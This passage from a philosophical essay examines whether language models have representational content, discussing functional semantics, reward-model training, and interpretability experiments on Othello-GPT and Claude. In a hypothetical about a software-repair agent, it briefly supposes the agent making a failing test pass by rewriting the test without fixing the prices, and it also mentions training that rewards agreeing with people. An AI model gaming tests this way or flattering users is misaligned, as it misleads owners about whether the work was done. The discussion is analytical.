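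Goldstein and Levinstein defend pre-training by suggesting that a model might represent the world as a means of predicting text. Representing some physics, for example, would help it predict the next line of a physics textbook. This is a good reply, since a heart's pumping is also a means to something else. But it supports content about the world only where tracking the world predicts text better than tracking how people write. After Poland's move, a state that followed the facts would make worse predictions, and further pre-training would weaken it. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious, and think prediction alone is most likely to be enough in areas such as board games, where the rules and the position determine which moves can come next.

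Feedback may not connect a model with the world either. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that states in a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. The way developers train reward models supports this. In the formula that Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give, the error for a pair of answers is

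−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other, the error is about 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer two points below, the error is about 2.13. The formula takes no account of whether the preferred answer is true. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw", and training would reinforce it.

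As with the frog, more than one description of a state's content fits, because a state in a model may correlate with words, with people's beliefs and with the facts. A fly feeds a frog whatever the fly looks like, but a true answer earns no reward if the rater thinks it is false. So when raters judge answers from memory, training probably selects for agreement with their beliefs. This argument is weaker when the reward depends on running a program, because the program can crash even if everyone believes it works.

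In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) doubts that feedback makes much difference to content. He holds that it controls a model's output without significantly altering its internal representations, and he notes that earlier GPT models worked similarly before developers introduced such methods. Even if he is right, a state could gain a new function without changing, as feathers may have done. That depends on whether feedback would have weakened the state if the state had not helped to produce good answers, which may be true of only some states.

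### Functions from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that we stop relying on training history. On this account, an AI system has a deployment function to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. If Poland moved its capital, "Warsaw" would immediately become the wrong answer to a question about where the capital is, whatever answer training had rewarded. Even a digital Swampman, a model whose weights came about by chance, would have a function once somebody used it.

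One difficulty is that nobody planned what goes on inside a model. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of an opaque neural network can't get functions from their engineers' intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. The abstract gives Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater, as a counterexample. The Romans didn't know that certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. On this account, forming those plates was still the minerals' function, because it contributed to what the Romans wanted the concrete for. Similarly, a part of a model can have a deployment function if it contributes to what people use the model for, even if nobody knows what the part does.

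The abstract sets three requirements for a theory of functions in AI. Functions must be normative, so that a part that doesn't do its job counts as malfunctioning. On Cummins's theory, it would merely be doing something else. Functions must also allow for misrepresentation and be relevant to what researchers are trying to explain. Functions from training can meet the first two requirements, but the abstract argues that only deployment functions meet the third. Researchers who study the insides of models usually want to predict failures and make models more useful, so they care about the tasks people now use a model for, which may differ from what training rewarded.

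The account's definition of misrepresentation is too broad. It holds that a part misrepresents something if its function is to carry information about that thing and it fails to do so. The deer's diseased optic nerve failed in that way without giving the deer any false information.

The argument from relevance is also weaker than it looks. Suppose training rewarded a model for agreeing with people, and a hospital now uses it to check diagnoses. When the model agrees with a doctor's mistake, its deployment function explains why this is a failure, but its training explains why it happened. Researchers would need to know about the training to predict the next failure. They therefore have a use for both kinds of function.

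Deployment functions also depend on who is using the model. A state could have one content when a geography teacher uses the model and another when a novelist does, even if nothing inside the model differs. This isn't absurd, since the content of a column of mercury can also vary with its user. But the content then depends on people's purposes, whereas Harnad wanted to know whether a machine's states could have meaning of their own.

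AI researchers may also mean something different by "representation". Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the AI concept differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science, including in how it treats content and misrepresentation. If they are right, deployment functions could suit AI research well without showing that models represent things as brains do.

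### The meaning of a model's words

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that philosophers have concentrated too much on inner states. An ant that happens to trace a sentence about Nero in the sand hasn't said anything. Grindrod recommends using theories of how words get their meaning to find out whether a model is like the ant. On Gareth Evans's theory of names, some people know the person who has the name, and others pick up the name from them. A model can't belong to the first group, but it can use a name that other people have established, as a child can use Nero's name after reading about him. A model's answer could then be about Warsaw even if none of the model's inner states were.

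This is plausible for the answer, as it is for the word "poison". But it doesn't explain why the model gave that answer, and functional semantics is a theory of the states that produce behaviour.

Arai and Tsugawa also start from language. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains the meaning of words by the inferences people make with them and the norms that govern those inferences, rather than by what the words represent. They combine this with a consensus theory of truth. The Kraków example seems awkward for this view, because until the news spreads, the consensus is that "Warsaw" is correct.

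Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, sets a more demanding standard. Under her Functioning Criterion, a system understands meanings only if the meanings of its states help to causally explain how it works and what it does. This is close to Bolton and Hill's claim that meaning regulates action. Titus argues that ChatGPT and similar systems don't meet the criterion. People place words according to the words' meanings, so a system that tracks only the placement of words will produce text that looks meaningful. Its behaviour, she writes, "piggybacks on human capacities for meaningful language use".

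Titus was writing about systems optimised to predict text, and she judged that fine-tuning had not changed ChatGPT enough to matter. She expected her argument to largely hold for more advanced models too. The argument is harder to apply to a system that has learned from whether its actions work, because word statistics are then only part of what shaped it. Such training wouldn't by itself show that the system meets her criterion, since one would also have to examine how it works inside.

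The octopus thought experiment is out of date for a similar reason. The octopus can only send messages, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière describe current systems that combine language models with external memory, tools and the ability to run code. In one version of the story, an islander invents a catapult and tells the octopus about it. An octopus that could build the catapult and see whether it threw anything would be much better placed to find out what the message was about.

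### Agency and unity of purpose

A system could have states with content and still not be an agent. Shea's theory assigns contents to states largely one at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that the contents fit together. On Dennett's approach, they must fit together to some extent, because an observer ascribes beliefs and goals only where behaviour forms a coherent pattern. In *Representation and Agency*, a 2026 post on The Brains Blog, Shea argues that realists about representation should also require coherence before calling an AI system an agent.

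Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants his friends to think well of him. If he weighs these goals in a fairly stable way, he can make progress with both. If he acts for one at the expense of the other and then does the reverse a moment later, he undermines himself, however well he plans each step. Shea regards agency as a matter of degree and accepts that people are often incoherent. He adds that more sophisticated ways of pursuing goals make such conflict more likely, so engineers who want to build agents will have to give them ways to balance their goals.

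Coherence also matters for Bolton and Hill's theory, because if a system's goals changed from moment to moment, it would be hard to say what its behaviour was appropriate to. Goldstein and Levinstein think models represent the world, but leave open whether the outputs are stable enough for the models to count as pursuing goals. In 2024 they found the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive.

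### A chatbot and a software agent

A chatbot asked for the capital of Poland answers "Warsaw". On Bolton and Hill's definition, what the state behind the answer is about depends on when producing that word would be appropriate. If the chatbot's goal is to continue the text in a likely way, the answer is appropriate when "Warsaw" is a likely continuation, and the state is about words. If its goal is to tell the user the capital, the answer is appropriate when Warsaw is the capital, and the state is about Poland. The definition alone doesn't determine which goal the chatbot has.

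Bolton and Hill's comparison with an aeroplane suggests that they could appeal to the goals of the people who build and use the chatbot, much as the deployment theory does. But they are mainly interested in how flexibly a system deals with its environment. Den Boer reports their view that the human brain can work adequately only if it is functionally engaged with its surroundings. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has very little engagement of this kind. The case that its state has content about Poland would be stronger if the same state also helped it to plan a visit to the Polish parliament or address a letter to a ministry. The state would then lead to different behaviour for different goals, as a belief about rain does.

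An agent that repairs software interacts more with its environment. Suppose an online shop is charging some customers too little, and the owner asks an AI agent to fix the program. The agent searches the files, runs the tests and finds that one fails. It edits the checkout code so a discount applies once instead of twice, then runs the tests again.

The edit is appropriate if the program was applying the discount twice, so by Bolton and Hill's test, some state of the agent represents that it was. If the fault was really in how the program rounds prices, that state is false, and the program's test will probably still fail. The agent can use this result to discover its own mistake, which interactivists consider especially important, and look elsewhere. The same state could also lead the agent to explain the fault to the owner or list the customers who paid too little. A researcher could work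 out what the agent represents from several such actions, as the woman's doctor does from her tins and windows.

The researcher would also have to work out the agent's goal. The owner wants correct prices, but training may have rewarded passing tests. The same edit usually achieves both, but an agent can also make a failing test pass by rewriting the test, without correcting the prices. If the researcher saw only the rewritten test, she couldn't tell whether the agent had wrongly represented the test as faulty or had represented it correctly and aimed only to pass it. She could learn more by preventing the agent from changing the tests, or by telling it that they were correct, and watching what it did next. The difference matters to the owner because better information might correct a false belief but wouldn't change the agent's goal.

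Shea's condition also matters here. If the agent left the tests unchanged in one session and rewrote them in the next for no apparent reason, it might have no settled goal of its own. The owner's goal would still determine whether the repair was good, but would be a poor guide to what the agent's states represented.

It is also unclear what has these states. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such systems belongs to the underlying language model, a planning module, the model and its tools together, or a process that extends over time. Suppose the agent writes "discount applied twice" in a file and reads it an hour later. The note has a meaning in English, but it also guides the agent's next edit, much as a memory might. Bolton and Hill treat carrying information as a property of the whole system that responds to a signal, so they should probably assign the content to the model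 and tools together, provided these work as one system.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents may not match human concepts, because models' histories and standards of success differ so much from ours. Bolton and Hill can accept this, as they do for the deer, which has no word for "tiger". For example, an agent might treat several faults as the same because one kind of edit fixes them all, although programmers have no name for what those faults have in common.

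## What experiments on language models show about representation

When a software agent rewrites a failing test, its owner can only guess from its behaviour whether it wrongly represented the test as faulty or simply aimed to pass it. A researcher with access to the underlying model can also record every number it computes, change some of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a patient's brain. But she still needs to decide what would show that a number, or a pattern of numbers, represents something.

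### Four tests

Functional semantics and recent philosophical work on language models together suggest four tests of whether a state represents a condition:

1. The state carries information about the condition.
2. The system uses that information to produce its behaviour.
3. The behaviour is appropriate to the condition, given some goal.
4. The state can be wrong, meaning that it can occur and have its usual effects when the condition doesn't hold.

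Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes criteria much like the first, second and fourth. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) in effect divides the second into several parts. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable behaviour that persists through small changes in circumstances, and the state must play a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

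Harding meets part of the third test, which comes from Bolton and Hill, by fixing a task in advance and asking what a state represents relative to that task. Yetman objects that a person's map of Toronto should help to explain how she gets between any two parts of the city, not just how she made one journey. Bolton and Hill should agree, since on their theory one belief can guide many different actions.

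Functional semantics needs the fourth test because the theory ties content to the possibility of error. Yetman leaves the test out because accuracy and success do not always go together. For example, a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly is good enough for a driver who never leaves the highways. But this shows only that a false state can be harmless.

### Reading a model's states and changing them

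As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These differ from one input to the next, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of the input from the activations. Yetman gives the example of a translation model whose input may be English or French. If a probe can identify the language from the activations alone, even for sentences it wasn't trained on, then the activations carry information about the language.

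A successful probe meets the first test, but that test is easy to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could therefore find in the activations anything it could have found in the sentence. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with a board game. A probe might recover the list of moves from a model's activations, learn the rules during its own training, and work out where the pieces were, even though the model had never done so.

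Researchers therefore prefer simple probes. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results, so it does little computation of its own. But even a simple probe can pick up the wrong property. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The probes seemed to work well until the researchers tried them on negated versions of the same statements, where some did worse than chance. The probes had probably picked up something that usually accompanies truth in the original statements, so a probe's accuracy on one set of statements isn't enough to show that it reads the model's beliefs.

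To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers need to intervene on the activations and see how the output changes. The output also has to change in the right way. Harding considers a model that has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If erasing the information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researchers have disturbed something else. Harding also recommends checking that probes for other properties still give the same readings after the intervention, because the same activations can carry information about many things.

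An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because two parts of a network can do the same job. Intervening on one may then change nothing, even though the network was using it. Yetman compares this to the case of a house that is struck by lightning during a kitchen fire. Both were burning the house down, but preventing only one would not have saved it.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) reports a clear case in which probes and interventions disagree. Darade and Thorat trained small networks to find a given digit of a number written in another base. For example, 100 in base 6 is 244, so its middle digit is 4. One way to find that digit is to divide 100 by 6, round down to 16, and take the remainder when 16 is divided by 6. The networks were right more than 99 per cent of the time, and at one position in the input a linear probe could recover the rounded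 quotient (16 in this example) with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. These results made it look as though the networks were doing the division.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer received from that position with what it would have received in another problem. If the position had been supplying the quotient, using a problem with a different number or base should have changed the answer, but it never did. The answer changed only when the task in the other problem was to find a different digit, and then it changed almost every time. So the position was passing the rest of the network information about which digit to find, not the quotient that the probe had read there. Probes could even recover much of the quotient from untrained networks with random weights, which were not using it.

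### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiments that combine probes with interventions are early ones that used a small network and the board game Othello. Two players take turns to place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, Black can play in the empty square, but if the white disc were black, that move would trap nothing in the row.

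In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3", and learned to predict the next one. The training data did not specify that the game had a board and two colours, or which squares were next to each other. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

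The model had not simply memorised the games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of them. When they tested that copy on games with all four openings, only 0.02 per cent of its predictions were illegal moves.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. Probes with one extra layer were wrong about only 1.7 per cent. The same probes were wrong about a quarter of the squares when applied to an untrained network, so training had made the board much easier to read.

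To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 such errors without the change and 0.12 with it.

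Li and colleagues repeated this with a thousand boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, and the errors in the network's predictions fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Because the predictions fit even these boards, the result is evidence against the suspicion that the activations only record which moves came before.

By Bolton and Hill's definition, the altered network makes a mistake. Suppose the middle disc in the row is white and the researchers make the network's state for it read as black. The network now gives the empty square a low probability, which is appropriate if the disc is black and the goal is to predict a legal move. The state therefore has the false content that the disc is black. The network also misreads a signal, because it responds to the new activations as a sign of a black disc, although a researcher produced them. A doctor who massages a patient's neck causes a similar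 misreading in the brainstem. The network's goal is the same whether it comes from training or from use, because the researchers trained the network to predict legal moves and used it to do so.

The researchers introduced these errors themselves. It would be more impressive to find the network making an illegal move on its own, show that it represented some disc as the wrong colour, and fix the move by correcting that colour. Harding proposes this as the test for misrepresentation, and gives the example of a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, then changing its activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make it accept the sentence. Othello-GPT rarely makes illegal moves, so there are few opportunities to run such a test on it.

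The network can undo an error, however. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc in one layer, and the next layer changed it back. They had to repeat the change in later layers before it lasted, presumably because those layers could still compute the true colour from the earlier moves. This is modest self-correction, but it doesn't involve detecting that a move went badly, which interactivists would want.

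Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because of how the researchers had labelled the discs. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. When Nanda and colleagues labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. They could then flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports a linear encoding of the board.

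Functional semantics gives a reason to prefer the new labels, "mine" and "yours". Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, and a disc's colour matters only because it shows whose it is. The new labels therefore describe how the state affects what the network does.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that, according to later studies, the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often identified the legal moves correctly before it represented the whole board correctly. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a shortcut may be enough. Altering the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, which suggests that the network was using both the representation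 and a shortcut.

### Tracing the steps inside Claude

Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters and was trained only on Othello. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot Anthropic released in 2024. A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's processing using 30 million "features", each active on only a few inputs and often with an obvious subject. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their findings by changing the corresponding activations in Claude itself.

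In one experiment, researchers gave Claude the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Between the features for Dallas and those for Austin, they found features for Texas, although the word "Texas" was not in the prompt. When they suppressed these and activated features for California instead, Claude answered "Sacramento". So Claude had identified the state before the capital, although the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

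An experiment with opposites provides better evidence for the third test. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. When they instead replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", Claude gave a synonym of "small". The same state led to different answers depending on the task, as a belief about rain leads to different actions depending on what someone wants. The state is also unlikely to be about an English word, though it could still be about something that translations share rather than size in the world.

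Lindsey and colleagues also found states that look more like plans. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before Claude began the second line, which ended with "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the ending and the words that led up to it. In a sample of 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line, and Claude ended the second line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

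The fourth test doesn't really apply to such a state. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" can fail, but like other instructions it is neither true nor false. The plan also lasts for only one line of verse, while a software agent may pursue a goal for hours.

The most relevant case for the fourth test is a mistake that Claude made without any interference. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Claude named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about a less famous researcher, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one.

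The researchers' explanation is that Claude has features, active by default, that lead it to decline a question. Other features, which they label "known answer", suppress these when a question concerns something familiar, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, presumably because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. This is close to Harding's test, because correcting a state improved the output.

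Whether the state was wrong depends on what it represented. If the features represent that a name is familiar, they were correct about Karpathy, and the mistake was to treat a familiar name as a reason to answer. If they represent that Claude can answer the question, they were wrong. The same difficulty arose with the frog, whose cells might represent food or only small dark things. Bolton and Hill's definition favours the view that the features represent that Claude can answer, because they lead Claude to answer, which is appropriate only when it has an answer to give. But this is one example, and the effect required a large change to the activations.

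Continuing this work on later models, Anthropic's researchers reported in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of much more automatic processing, according to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. If so, those representations would be good candidates for the third test, because a state that is available for both reporting and reasoning can serve many different goals. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model. Functional semantics would predict this, since it holds that a state matters because of what the rest of the system does with it.

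### Heuristics, labels and unnatural states

One objection is that models succeed through a patchwork of tricks, which it is misleading to call representations. Claude's arithmetic seems to support this. To add 36 and 59, it estimates that the answer is near 92, separately recalls that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and combines the two to get 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which they carry the 1. A model's account of its own processing is therefore poor evidence of what its states represent.

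The older language model BERT used a cruder rule to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. By that rule, "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". The rule worked well on common test sets but failed on sentences that researchers had chosen to expose it.

Yetman replies that behaviour is robust only relative to some range of circumstances. A person who finds her way by always turning right will succeed in some towns but not others. BERT's tracking of shared words is a good explanation of why it did well on the common test sets, but its failures elsewhere matter a great deal in judging whether it understood the sentences.

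A system that relies on heuristics can still represent things, so this objection is less serious for Bolton and Hill than it seems. The deer uses a heuristic when it detects tigers by their stripes, and its alarm still represents danger. Using many heuristics can even strengthen the case for a representation if they all contribute to one state that the rest of the system relies on, as may happen with the board in Othello-GPT. The objection is more serious where no such state exists and each heuristic produces its own output directly. A researcher might then find a label that fits all the model's successes, although nothing inside it corresponds to that label.

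This leads to a second worry, that researchers find what their methods and labels allow. The linear probes failed with one set of labels for the Othello discs and succeeded with another. In the work on Claude, the features belong to a second network that imitates the model imperfectly, and people named and grouped them by hand. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they describe are successes.

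The researchers also chose their labels before intervening, and they intervened in Claude itself. If "Texas" had been a bad label, they would have had no reason to expect "Sacramento" after replacing it with California. The method therefore affects which internal states researchers discover more than it affects whether those states do anything. How precisely a label fits remains uncertain, as the "known answer" features show.

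The interventions may also give misleading results, because removing or multiplying part of a network's activity can put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the new features at about six times their normal level to turn opposites into synonyms. Yetman describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its original activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This does not show that Claude ever represents itself as a bridge when nobody is interfering with it, just as moving a patient's arm with an electrode does not show what normally moves the arm.

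Some methods can reduce this problem. Darade and Thorat inserted activations that the same network had produced for another problem, so that each part at least received input it might normally receive. Harding suggests comparing an intervention with random changes of the same size. If random changes disrupt the output just as much, the effect is not specific to the intended change. The results on impossible Othello boards are also reassuring, because a network that had merely been disrupted would be unlikely to pick out the legal moves so accurately.

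### Which states pass

The four tests give quite different results for the states in these experiments.

| State | Carries information | The system uses it | Behaviour suits it, given a goal | Can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient in the digit-finding networks | Yes | No, on the route tested | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Truth of a statement in LLaMA | Doubtful | Not shown by probes | Not shown | Not shown |
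| Disc on a square in Othello-GPT | Yes | Yes | Yes, for predicting legal moves | Yes, after an alteration |
| "Texas" in Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes, for naming a capital | Yes, after an alteration |
| "Small" in Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes, for two different tasks | Yes, after an alteration |
| Planned rhyme in Claude | Yes, about the word to come | Yes | Yes, for finishing the line | A plan is not true or false |
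| "Known answer" in Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes, for deciding whether to answer | Probably, in an ordinary answer |

Researchers have focused far more on the first two tests than on the others. In most of these experiments a state serves a single task, so they provide little evidence about whether it would guide behaviour flexibly in pursuit of different goals. Researchers also created nearly all the errors themselves, so the experiments show that a state could be false but not that false states explain models' ordinary mistakes.

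Both gaps matter for the agent that repairs an online shop. Suppose it has mistaken a rounding fault for a doubled discount. A researcher could look for the internal state responsible, correct it, and see whether the agent then turned to the rounding code. She could also check whether the same state shaped what the agent told the owner. If it did, and correcting it changed both the repair and the explanation in the right way, the state would pass all four tests in a system that acts on the world. Finding the agent's goal would be harder, because the researcher would need a state that stayed much the same over hours of work while the agent's representation of the program kept changing.
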